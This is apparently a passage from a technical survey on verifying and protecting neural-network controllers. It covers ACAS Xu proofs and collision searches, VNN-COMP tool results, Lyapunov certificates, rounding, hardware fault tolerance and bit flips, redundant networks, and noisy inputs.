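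| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41; 4 ran out of time |
| 2. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; violated by 35 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the own aircraft: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
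| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
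| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The 41 proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours and 1.5 million case splits in total, far fewer splits than 2³⁰⁰. These were the first such proofs for networks of this size. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

The violation of property 8 was a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already suggested it, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. The 35 violations of property 2 were later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory and so may give "clear of conflict" a poor score even when the intruder is far away. The requirement itself was wrong, a failure of validation that proof does not prevent, though it did reveal this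 one.

A reviewer who reads code can also notice something that nobody asked about, whereas a verification program checks only the properties it is given. Finding the right properties when there are only examples to go by is a separate problem. Even a well-chosen property can guarantee less than its wording suggests. Property 3 requires a network to advise a turn when two aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying almost straight at each other, each at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet in that time, while a near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet. All 42 networks satisfy the property, but if the two aircraft are at the same height, the required turn comes far too late to prevent a near mid-air collision.

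### Following the aircraft

Safety requires that the aircraft never collide, which depends on a series of advisories and on how the own aircraft moves in response to each. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that no collision occurs under favourable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the own aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once. A real system would have to cope with much more, but it should at least be safe under these conditions.

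Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 small regions of position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each region, their program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the own aircraft was following a given advisory. It then runs the networks on those earlier positions and discards any from which the system would have issued a different advisory. The program repeats this second by second. If no earlier positions are left, nothing leads to that collision. If it reaches a position where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart and the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision.

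There are infinitely many earlier positions, so the program cannot run the networks on all of them. Bak and Tran avoid this problem by adding a step to the controller that rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before it reaches the network. The network then behaves like a large lookup table, so nobody needs to reason about its ReLUs. The method works for networks of any size or type as long as they have few inputs.

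The proof failed, usually within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the collision paths with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the own aircraft is slow and the intruder is fast. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but too late to avoid it. In a more worrying case, the intruder is catching up from behind, and the own aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system orders a turn back into it.

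A third collision came at the end of a 159-second encounter. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right", just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. Someone checking outputs one at a time would have found it only if they had thought to compare those two inputs.

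Despite the paper's title, these results do not show that the compression caused the collisions. The collision caused by the system's limited range might well have happened with the original table too. The results do show that random simulation would have missed much of the problem. With the aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. Across all 150 million encounters that Bak and Tran simulated at the same height, the own aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a collision, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882. With the aircraft at changing heights, 150 million encounters produced only about seven collisions.

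Bak and Tran did prove safety for a smaller range of conditions, with the own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. When they tried 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision. The successful proof applies to the system with rounding, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through between checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

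Other programs work forwards from a set of possible starting states. They compute a set containing every command the network could give, then a set containing every state the plant could reach as a result, and repeat. Because each set is slightly too large, the errors can build up until the final set includes a collision that could never happen. According to Bak and Tran, people had used such methods on this version of ACAS Xu only for specific scenarios with small sets of starting states.

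### How far the tools have come

The ACAS Xu properties are now a standard benchmark in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. In the 2025 edition, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours of computing per set. The sets differed greatly in network size and in the properties to be verified.

| Network | Parameters | Question | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
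| Classifiers for chatbot and medical sentences | 4,000 | Does every point in a box around similar sentences get the right class? | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties | 116 seconds |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Can small changes to one image alter its class? | 480 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Can small changes to one image alter its class? | 100 seconds |

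The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, more than ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. This difference overstates the progress since 2017, because some of the questions about VGGNet16 concern changes to a single pixel. The size of the set X matters as much as the size of the network. For a large image network, X is normally a tiny neighbourhood of one image, while a controller receives a great many images. The organisers and proposers also simplified some of the networks. For example, the object detector in the competition is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller core.

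In the main track, Kaulen and colleagues count how many problems each tool solved, by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. They count wrong answers in two ways, depending on how strictly a counterexample must violate the property.

| Tool | Problems solved | Wrong or unsupported answers, strict rule | The same, allowing a tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
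| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

The second-placed tool solved 95% as many problems as the winner, and the tool with the fewest solved 43% as many. These totals mostly reflect small networks, since the sentence classifiers alone account for 1,080 of the problems. They are also not a success rate for real controllers, because the proposers of several sets had removed the easy problems.

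The wrong answers matter more for a safety case. SobolBox samples inputs and reports "no violation" with high confidence but without proof. The main methods of the other tools are meant to be sound, meaning that they never call a false property proved. NNV also has a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. To catch some of the false proofs that every tool would miss, the SoundnessBench problem set contains only false properties, with counterexamples that standard search methods have trouble finding.

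A safety case could avoid relying on the tool if the tool produced a proof that a separate, much simpler program could check. Kaulen and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next edition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

### Proving that a controller settles

Backward and forward searches have to follow the plant step by step. Control engineers have an older method that covers a run of any length at once. They look for a Lyapunov function, a formula V that gives every state a number, somewhat like the height of a ball in a bowl. V has to be zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it has to fall at every step:

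V(next state) < V(current state)

Suppose this condition holds for every state in which V is below some limit c. A system that starts in one of these states can never leave the set, because V would have to rise. The condition therefore applies at every later step, and under mild technical assumptions the system settles at the target.

A very small neural controller shows how this becomes a question about a network. Let the plant be a position x to which the controller adds a correction u each second, so that the next position is x + u. The controller has two ReLU neurons:

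u = −½ ReLU(x) + ½ ReLU(−x)

This gives −x/2 for both positive and negative x, so the position halves every second. The Lyapunov function is the distance from zero, V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Because the controller, the plant and V are all built from sums and ReLUs, an engineer can join them into one larger network that outputs V(next state) − V(current state), then use a verification program to check whether the output is negative for every x in the region except 0. This is the same question about X and Y as at the beginning of the section, but the answer covers the whole future of the closed loop.

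For more complicated plants, nobody can write V down directly, so researchers train a second network to serve as V and then verify the result. A related certificate addresses safety rather than settling, by marking out a set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the controlled plant can never leave.

VNN-COMP 2025 included both kinds of certificate. The Lyapunov problems concern a four-rotor drone that moves only in a vertical plane, and their networks have six inputs and only 275 parameters. The safety certificates cover nine common control tasks with two to six state variables, in networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. None of the certificate problems therefore has more than six state variables, while a drone flying freely in three dimensions needs about twelve. The problems stay small partly because a certificate must hold throughout a region of states, whereas a proof about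 an image classifier covers only the surroundings of one image. The tools are improving, and the α,β-CROWN team reports that a new technique more than halved the running time for Lyapunov problems. But each certificate applies to only one fixed set of weights, so a network that keeps learning in operation would need another kind of argument.

### Rounding

Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format has too few digits to store the extra 1. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 1. Two processors that add the same terms in a different order can therefore give different outputs for the same network and input.

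In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers encountered for the first time counterexamples that violated a property on the computer where a tool had found them, but not when the organisers ran them on another. They therefore scored the tools both strictly and with a tolerance. A difference of one millionth turned another 19 of NNV's answers and 18 of CORA's into errors.

The verification program also introduces rounding errors. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex checked its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and went back to the original equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They say these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them. Some later tools, such as PyRAT, are designed to allow for rounding in their bounds. Bak and Tran avoid the problem inside the network by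 running it on every rounded input, but a developer relying on this would have to make sure that the aircraft's processor gives the same outputs.

Rounding seems the more manageable of the two gaps between a proof and a real controller. Developers can prove a slightly stronger property than they need, for example that the right advisory scores better than the others by a clear margin, so that small rounding differences between processors do not change the result. This works only if someone has calculated how large those differences can get.

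### The plant in the proof

A closed-loop proof also needs a model of the plant, and engineers can only find out how far that model is from reality by measuring. A proof that used the model in InnoCube's training simulator, for example, would have applied only to a satellite whose reaction wheels always respond.

The usual remedy is to build uncertainty into the model, so that it gives a set of possible next states instead of one, and the proof has to cover them all. Bak and Tran mention an earlier analysis of a simpler system related to ACAS Xu, whose method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and a pilot's delay. The analysis took 227 processor-hours even though both aircraft had fixed speeds. Allowing for more uncertainty makes the sets larger and a proof harder to find, but sets that are too small can leave out states the real system could reach.

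Sometimes the model is itself a neural network. The VNN-COMP drone problems replace the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate the drone, so the verification tools do not have to handle sines and cosines. The certificate then holds for the imitation, and extending it to the drone requires a separate bound on the difference between the two.

Cameras make this harder still, because the proof needs a model of everything the camera might see. One VNN-COMP problem concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Nobody can list all possible images of a taxiway, so the researchers put an image-generating network in front of the controller. It takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces the matching picture. The verification tools then have four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. A proof covers every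 picture the generator can produce but no others, so it would not cover a wet taxiway with reflections if the generator never produces one.

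## Does a network keep working when its parts fail?

The proofs in the previous section apply to a network whose weights are exactly those that training produced. In a working controller, radiation can change a bit in memory, a connection can break, or a circuit can leak charge. Kosiński and Kozłowski listed the ability to keep working when some elements are damaged as an advantage of neural networks. If that held in general, a network would need less duplicated hardware than other safety-critical electronics.

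This section covers faults in the hardware that computes the network. Damage to the plant, such as a jammed rudder, and noise in the inputs are separate problems, although people sometimes use "fault tolerance" for all three. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) also distinguishes fault tolerance from graceful degradation. A fault-tolerant system still works properly after a fault, while a system that degrades gracefully gets gradually worse as the damage grows instead of failing all at once. If a steering network's error grew smoothly from one degree to ten, the network would degrade gracefully, but the car would still leave the road.

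### The analogy with the brain

Brains lose neurons all the time without obvious effect, and many engineers expected the same of artificial networks. May and Hammerstrom (1988), in *Fault Simulation of a Wafer-Scale Integrated Neural Network*, studied manufacturing faults in very large networks on silicon. They assumed that neural networks degrade gracefully.

Some early experiments seemed to confirm that a network keeps working when its parts fail. *Fault-tolerance of a neural network solving the traveling salesman problem* reports more than 4,000 simulations of a network that looks for a short round trip through 10, 20 or 30 cities. The researchers fixed up to 13 elements permanently at 0 or 1 and found the network's fault tolerance "extreme". But small errors matter less in this task because many round trips are nearly as short as the best one. A controller usually has fewer acceptable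 answers, and each answer affects its next input.

Results also varied for networks that store patterns and recall them from partial cues. Kulakov and colleagues mention a study in which such a network tolerated the loss of up to 40% of its units. *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories* concludes that this type of network is not automatically fault tolerant. How much damage it survives depends heavily on the type of fault assumed and on what the network has stored.

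George Bolt asked in the subtitle of his University of York thesis, *Fault tolerance in artificial neural networks* (1992), whether neural networks are inherently fault tolerant. Segee, in *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks* (1992), called the inference that artificial networks tolerate faults because brains do "simply not true". He studied function approximation, where a network learns a curve from sample points, a task close to what a controller does. In the usual layered network, losing a single parameter could ruin the learned curve.

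For example, suppose a network has to output 1 when its input is between 2 and 3, and 0 elsewhere. If its neurons have S-shaped activation functions, it can form this bump with two of them. One switches on at 2, and the other switches on at 3 with a negative weight that cancels the first. If the second neuron fails, the output is 1 for every input above 2. Segee found radial basis function networks much more tolerant of faults. Each hidden neuron in these networks responds most strongly near its own centre, and its response fades with distance, so one neuron can form the bump alone, and losing it leaves the output correct everywhere else. Segee similarly explains that when the shape of the activation function does not suit the curve, learning is hard and the result is sensitive to the loss of parameters.

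Multilayer networks did better in pattern recognition. *Determining and improving the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons* (Emmerson and Damper, 1993) reports some graceful degradation, with the single-layer network considerably less tolerant of faults than the others. A recogniser only has to score the right class above the rest, so its scores can shift a good deal before the answer changes.

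### An aircraft controller with parts missing

The most useful early experiment for control is a NASA study, *Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Neurocontrol Architectures*. Troudet and Merrill (1992) simulated a network that controls a fighter aircraft's pitch rate and airspeed by setting the fuel flow and the angle of the engine nozzle. They had in mind an analogue chip on which each weight and neuron is a separate physical part. The network has 13 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 neurons, two outputs and 250 weights, not counting biases. They set each weight or neuron output to zero in turn and simulated the aircraft's response to the pilot's commands.

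| Effect of losing one part | Weights | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's response becomes unstable | 5 of 250 | 5 of 20 |
| A lasting error, an oscillation or another noticeable loss | 10 of 250 | 3 of 20 |
| Little effect | 235 of 250 | 12 of 20 |

Training had thus spread the work over only part of the network. If every weight is equally likely to fail, a random weight failure has a 98% chance of leaving the aircraft stable. But the failure of any one of five weights or five neurons could violate the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures in large aircraft.

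The instability was a growing oscillation. InnoCube's standard controller would behave the same way if it lost its second term, which brakes the turn. The satellite would swing past the target, turn back and swing past again. With commands only once a second, each correction would come slightly late, so the swings would grow even if no single command looked very wrong.

Troudet and Merrill found that the size of a weight was an unreliable guide to its importance. The two most critical weights on the nozzle output were also the largest on that output. The weights on the fuel output were much larger, but the controller could lose any one of them and still follow commands satisfactorily. When the researchers removed several fuel weights at once, performance declined gracefully up to four, but with five or more removed, some responses departed significantly from normal.

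They then tried to spread the work more evenly by replacing a critical part with several weaker copies. If k parallel weights each carry 1/k of the original weight, losing one leaves (k − 1)/k of it. The critical input weight needed at least half of its value for stability, so two copies would be enough. The critical output weights needed two thirds, which requires three copies, and the critical neurons needed two thirds or three quarters, which requires three or four. On these figures, protecting all eight important neurons would take 36 hidden neurons instead of 20 and about 610 weights instead of 250, if each copy has its own connections.

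This protection works only for parts that stop producing output. A broken neuron can also get stuck at its highest or lowest output, which pushes the result in one direction whatever the remaining copies do. Troudet and Merrill achieved satisfactory fault tolerance only by retraining the network on the damaged hardware. They automated the procedure and showed that it could restore stability after single failures, but retraining may take too long for an unstable aircraft.

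### Training for damage

Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka (1994) point out in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks* that ordinary training produces such uneven networks because it is not designed to make them fault tolerant. It only lowers the error of the intact network. *Fault-tolerance characteristics of neural networks* demonstrates that networks that work identically when intact can differ significantly in reliability when the hardware fails. An acceptance test on undamaged hardware could not detect this difference.

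One remedy is to temporarily disable randomly chosen parts of the network during training, so that the rest learns to work without them. *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks* credits the idea to Séquin and Clay (1990). The method greatly increased fault tolerance. After this training, losing any single weight in Segee's radial basis networks either made no difference or slightly improved the result. Many developers now use a similar technique, called dropout, mainly to improve generalisation. It switches off random neurons during training.

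In *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, Murray and Edwards instead added random noise to the weights during training, and found all three improvements on two classification problems. Chin, Mehrotra and colleagues (1994) tried keeping all the weights small and adding hidden neurons to recover the performance this lost. They also repeatedly replaced neurons that contributed little to the output.

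Making a network less sensitive to one kind of fault can make it more sensitive to another. Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989), in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, studied a type of network that adds up several stored weights for each input and shares them between neighbouring inputs. With more sharing, the network generalised more widely and became less sensitive to lost weights, but more sensitive to weights stuck at their maximum. This is plausibly because each lost weight makes up a smaller part of any one output, while a stuck weight affects the outputs for more inputs.

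Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, looked at analogue neurons stuck at one of the supply voltages. If a neuron should output 0.1 and has an outgoing weight of 0.01, the result changes by 0.001 when the neuron outputs 0 instead, and by 0.009 when it sticks at 1. Capping each neuron's contribution limited such errors but required significantly more hidden neurons.

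Ten years later, Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, still had to argue that layered networks are not intrinsically fault tolerant. Even a single error can matter, and retraining does not always mask it completely.

### How far silent neurons can move the output

A developer can also calculate a guarantee. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of one hidden layer:

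output = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N y_N

Each neuron's output y_i lies between 0 and 1. If neuron i falls silent, the sum loses w_i y_i, which is at most the size of w_i. Several silent neurons together can therefore shift the sum by at most the number of failures times the largest weight, w_max. If the task allows an error of ε and the intact network never errs by more than ε′, it tolerates the loss of any

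N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_max

neurons. With a permitted error of 0.10, an actual error of at most 0.05 and no weight larger than 0.01, this gives 0.05 / 0.01, or five neurons. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, prove this result and show that nobody can improve on it without knowing more about the network. In the worst case, the neurons with the largest weights fail on an input where they are all fully active and where the intact network already makes its largest error in the same direction.

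Adding neurons can raise the number of failures a network is guaranteed to tolerate, but the guaranteed share of failures can't exceed the spare margin divided by the output's range. If the output sometimes has to reach 1 and no weight is larger than 0.01, the network needs at least 100 neurons. The five failures are then at most 5% of them, which matches the margin of 0.05. With ten times as many neurons, each with a tenth of the weight, the guarantee would cover 50 failures, which is again at most 5%.

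The margin also depends on ε′. To know it, a developer must know how far the intact network can be from the right answer on any input, and nobody has that figure when examples replace a specification. The other half of the calculation needs only the weights, and it guarantees that the damaged network stays close to the intact one, whether or not the intact one is right.

In a network with more layers, an error passes through all the later neurons on its way to the output. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui bound the total by

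C · Σ_l [ f_l · K^(L−l) · w^(L+1) · Π_(l′=l+1…L) (N_l′ − f_l′) · w^(l′) ]

L is the number of layers, N_l is the number of neurons in layer l, and f_l is the number of those that fail. w^(l) is the largest weight leading into layer l, where layer L + 1 is the output. K is the steepest slope of the activation function, and C is the largest value a faulty neuron can send, which is 1 for silent neurons with outputs between 0 and 1. Each later layer can multiply an error by the product of its number of working neurons, its largest weight and K.

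Suppose a network has three layers of 64 neurons and uses the common sigmoid activation function, whose steepest slope is 1/4. If no weight exceeds 0.1, one silent neuron in the last layer can shift the output by at most 0.1, and one in the first layer by at most 0.1 × (64 × 0.1 × ¼)², or about 0.26. If weights can be as large as 0.5, these limits rise to 0.5 for the last layer and 32 for the first. The limit of 32 is uninformative because 64 neurons with weights of at most 0.5 can't move the output by more than that in any case.

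The bound is this loose because it uses only the largest weight in each layer and assumes that all errors add up in the same direction. It also requires an activation function with a maximum, which ReLU does not have. For a ReLU network, the bounding methods from the previous section could supply the largest value each neuron reaches over a given set of inputs. They could also bound the effect of a particular fault using the actual weights, but every fault would need a new calculation.

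A limit on one output does not by itself show how the closed loop behaves, but in favourable cases a developer can use it in a stability proof. The small controller in the previous section halves the position x every second. If silent neurons shift each command by at most 0.05, the next position is at most |x|/2 + 0.05 from zero. This is less than |x| when |x| is above 0.1, so the position still moves to within 0.1 of the target and stays there. The proof covers every combination of faults that keeps the shift within the limit.

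Neurons that fail by sending arbitrary values are harder to tolerate. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call them Byzantine neurons and prove that no network can tolerate even one if the connections can carry values of any size, because the neuron can send a value too large for the others to offset. Fault tolerance can be guaranteed only if something limits the value, as a supply voltage does in an analogue circuit.

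### One flipped bit

Digital hardware sets no useful limit of this kind by default. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, a number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its value is

± 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

A weight of 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent is stored as 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first of these bits flips, the stored exponent becomes 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

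| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes | 2.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 | 2.5000002 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| First exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 3 × 10⁻³⁹, practically 0 |

Flipping the same bit is disastrous in one weight but only silences the other. Small weights are dangerous here, although they protect a network against silent neurons. The first exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, and flipping it produces an enormous number or an invalid value unless the weight is extremely small. A random flip in such a weight has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting this bit.

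Experimental results agree with the arithmetic. Li and colleagues studied how errors spread through image-recognition networks and, according to *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), found that flips in the high exponent bits of the weights caused disproportionately large deviations in the output. The same paper cites work in which single flips in the most significant bits brought a network close to random output. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) lists an earlier simulation of 19 image classifiers in which a network could lose more than 90% of its accuracy from the flip of one bit chosen for its effect. Deliberately chosen flips do far more harm than random ones, so tolerance of random faults is not evidence of safety against an attacker.

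*The Weight of a Bit* also tests real hardware, using electromagnetic pulses to disturb a memory chip that held the weights of four image classifiers. Accuracy fell significantly with 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point weights. Networks with 8-bit or 4-bit integer weights resisted the faults better, especially the larger networks. One reason is that a bit flip cannot push an integer weight outside its range. If 8 bits represent weights from −1 to just under 1 in steps of 1/128, no single flip can change a weight by more than 1, though a flipped sign bit still turns 0.5 into −0.5. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) also notes that faults in the sign bit and the high-order bits do the most damage in fixed-point networks, which store numbers in much the same way.

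The number format may therefore matter more than the parallel structure that the 1990s engineers had in mind. Developers often prune a network, removing its least important connections, to fit it onto a small chip. A study listed in *The Weight of a Bit* found that pruning made an 8-bit network more sensitive to faults, but older experiments by Carter and Segee, which Kulakov and colleagues review, found that it did not usually reduce fault tolerance much. The results may differ because the experiments used different networks. Either way, a developer who prunes a controller should repeat the fault tests afterwards.

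Sensitivity to faults also varies from layer to layer. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* cites experiments that showed this by lowering the supply voltage of reconfigurable chips to cause faults. It adds that the fault rates from such chips do not apply directly to other chips. A safety case must cover both how often a fault occurs and what it does, and injecting faults shows only what they do.

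### Networks on ordinary processors

The original claim assumed separate physical neurons. Some special chips have them, such as the brain-inspired IBM hardware that El Mhamdi and Guerraoui mention, which ran image networks on as little as 25 milliwatts. Most controllers run on ordinary processors, where a few arithmetic circuits calculate all the neurons in turn. If one of these circuits breaks, it can corrupt every neuron. If the processor stops, every neuron stops, and El Mhamdi and Guerraoui write that the unit of failure is then the whole machine.

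Separate neurons can also fail together if they share a chip. *SPIE's Neural network with distributed nodes provides fault tolerance* points out that a single impact, power failure or case of overheating can destroy such a network, and describes placing the neurons on separate pieces of hardware. This makes their failures somewhat more independent, but the designers then have to protect the wiring between the pieces.

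Morgan and Austin gave a simpler answer in 1995, that standard methods can provide the reliability when an ordinary computer emulates the network. One is triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of the hardware do the same calculation and a voter takes the majority result. Another is error-correcting memory, which stores a few extra bits with each word to repair a single flipped bit. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues discuss both methods for aircraft in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*. They call triplication expensive and add that, if faults are frequent, the system has to detect a failed copy and restart it.

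How much memory and computing time this takes depends on the network. InnoCube's controller has about 11,000 parameters, which take up 44 kilobytes as 32-bit numbers, so three copies would need 132 kilobytes. Running the network three times on the same chip would take about 114 of the 1,000 milliseconds available and would catch many temporary faults, but it wouldn't protect against the chip itself failing. The weights never change in flight, so the satellite could also store a checksum of them, recompute it every second and reload the weights from a protected copy if the checksums differed. For a controller this small, conventional protection takes little memory or time, and any fault tolerance in the network itself adds little.

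Large networks that process camera images are harder to protect. They need special accelerators with a lot of buffer memory, which Forsberg and colleagues describe as vulnerable to temporary faults, and running everything three times may take too much power or space. They point to an alternative by Schorn, Guntoro and Ascheid, in which a second, much smaller network checks the large one for signs of a critical hardware fault, and compares successive, similar images to improve detection. This method worked well when tested on road-sign recognition, and the second network is small enough to triplicate, but it is another trained network to verify.

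### Faults that nobody notices

A network is harder to maintain when its faults don't noticeably affect its performance. Suppose Troudet and Merrill's controller has lost four of its fuel weights. The aircraft may still fly within acceptable limits, so a test flight would not reveal the damage, but the next failure may cause a significant deviation. Kulakov and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a network can perform adequately up to some number of faults and then fail abruptly.

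They also warn that the effects of several faults do not simply add up. In the network that makes a bump from two neurons, losing the second neuron leaves the output at 1 for every input above 2, but losing the first as well brings it back to 0. With other weights, two faults that are harmless alone can be harmful together, so testing each part separately is not enough.

Testing every combination of bit flips is impractical. InnoCube's 11,000 parameters contain 352,000 bits, which can flip singly or in about 62 billion pairs. At a thousand tests per second, testing the single flips takes about six minutes and the pairs about two years, for only one input. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, call testing all failures on all inputs quixotic. Their bound on the expected error after a random crash requires neither these tests nor the training data. But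 the expected error is an average, so it can be small even if a few faults are disastrous.

Newer methods sample faults more efficiently. The effect of a flip depends on the stored value, so *TreeFI* (2026) sorts the values in each layer into ranges within which flips have similar effects, and runs more tests on the ranges that matter most for the estimate. This reduces the number of injected faults by a factor of up to 72, and by a factor of about 45 on average for the numbers that pass between neurons. On ResNet8, an image network small enough for researchers to inject every possible fault of that kind, its estimates were more accurate than those of earlier sampling methods. The result is still an estimate of how often single faults cause a failure. To show that no single fault is catastrophic, a developer would have to test all of them or prove a bound that covers them.

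It is often better to make the faults visible. A checksum reveals a flipped bit in a weight even if the output has not changed. A range check is even simpler. If the largest weight after training was 3, a stored weight of 10³⁸ must be wrong, though this check would miss a change from 0.5 to −0.5. Engineers can also test each part of a chip directly when it starts up. All these checks can detect hardware damage whether or not the network tolerates it.

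### Several different networks

Redundancy of this kind does not protect against a wrongly learned function, because three identical copies of the network would agree on the same wrong output even if their computers worked perfectly. For example, in one of the ACAS Xu collisions that Bak and Tran found, the system ordered the aircraft to turn back into the path of the intruder.

Some developers therefore combine different networks for the same task, each with its own architecture, training data or random starting weights. If each of three networks errs on 1% of inputs and their errors are independent, a majority vote fails only when at least two err on the same input. The probability of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single network, but running all three takes three times the computing.

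The calculation assumes that the networks err independently. Suppose instead that one in ten of each network's errors falls on inputs that all three get wrong, which make up 0.1% of all inputs. The remaining errors, at 0.9% per network, still coincide by chance on about 0.024% of inputs. The vote then fails on about 0.124% of inputs, or 1 in 800. Using nine networks would almost eliminate the chance coincidences but not the 0.1% of shared errors.

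Networks that learn from the same examples are likely to share errors, because they all miss the same rare situations and learn from any wrong labels. Training in a common simulator has the same effect. InnoCube's simulator did not include reaction wheels that ignore commands for 20 seconds, so no network trained in it, whatever its architecture, could have met that behaviour beforehand. Of the 36 ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues checked against one requirement, 35 violated it, and all 36 came from the same table. These networks handle different situations and don't vote with one another, but they show that separate networks can reliably reproduce a trait of their common source.

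DeepXplore's comparisons showed that different networks disagree often enough to be useful. In operation, the system can treat a disagreement as a warning that at least one network is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the networks are right, because comparing them cannot reveal an error they all share.

Forsberg and colleagues suggest watching a network with several kinds of monitor, each for its own task, such as detecting temporary hardware faults or inputs unlike the training data. Components that use different sensors or a hand-written rule share fewer causes of error than networks trained on the same images. Developers still have to estimate how often these components fail together, and they cannot calculate this by multiplying the separate error rates. Joint failures should also be rarer than single ones, so measuring their rate takes even more test data.

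## Does tolerance of noisy inputs make a network predictable?

Kosiński and Kozłowski also counted correct reactions to noisy or incomplete inputs among the advantages of networks. Engineers sometimes say more broadly that networks suit "fuzzy" tasks, meaning tasks in which the relation between inputs and outputs is imprecise, because the sensors are noisy or because nobody can say exactly which output is right. This differs from fuzzy logic, which uses rules with degrees of truth and can be exact. For example, a person two metres from a robot might count as "close" to degree 0.7. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (1997), by Nabney, Paven and colleagues working with Lloyd's Register, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, describes the tasks that suit networks as typically complex, poorly understood and imprecise.

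### Averaging out noise

Suppose a network learns from recordings of a skilled operator who, in the same situation, opened a valve to 48, 53, 49 and 50 per cent. The single output with the smallest total squared error is the mean, 50. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) gives the general rule that a sufficiently flexible network, trained on enough examples to minimise squared error, learns the average of the example outputs for each input. If the operator's deviations are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the average of 100 examples is typically off by only 0.2 points.

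Real inputs almost never repeat exactly, but a smooth function gives similar outputs for similar inputs and so averages over neighbouring examples. A network that fits every example exactly also learns the operator's deviations, which is called overfitting.

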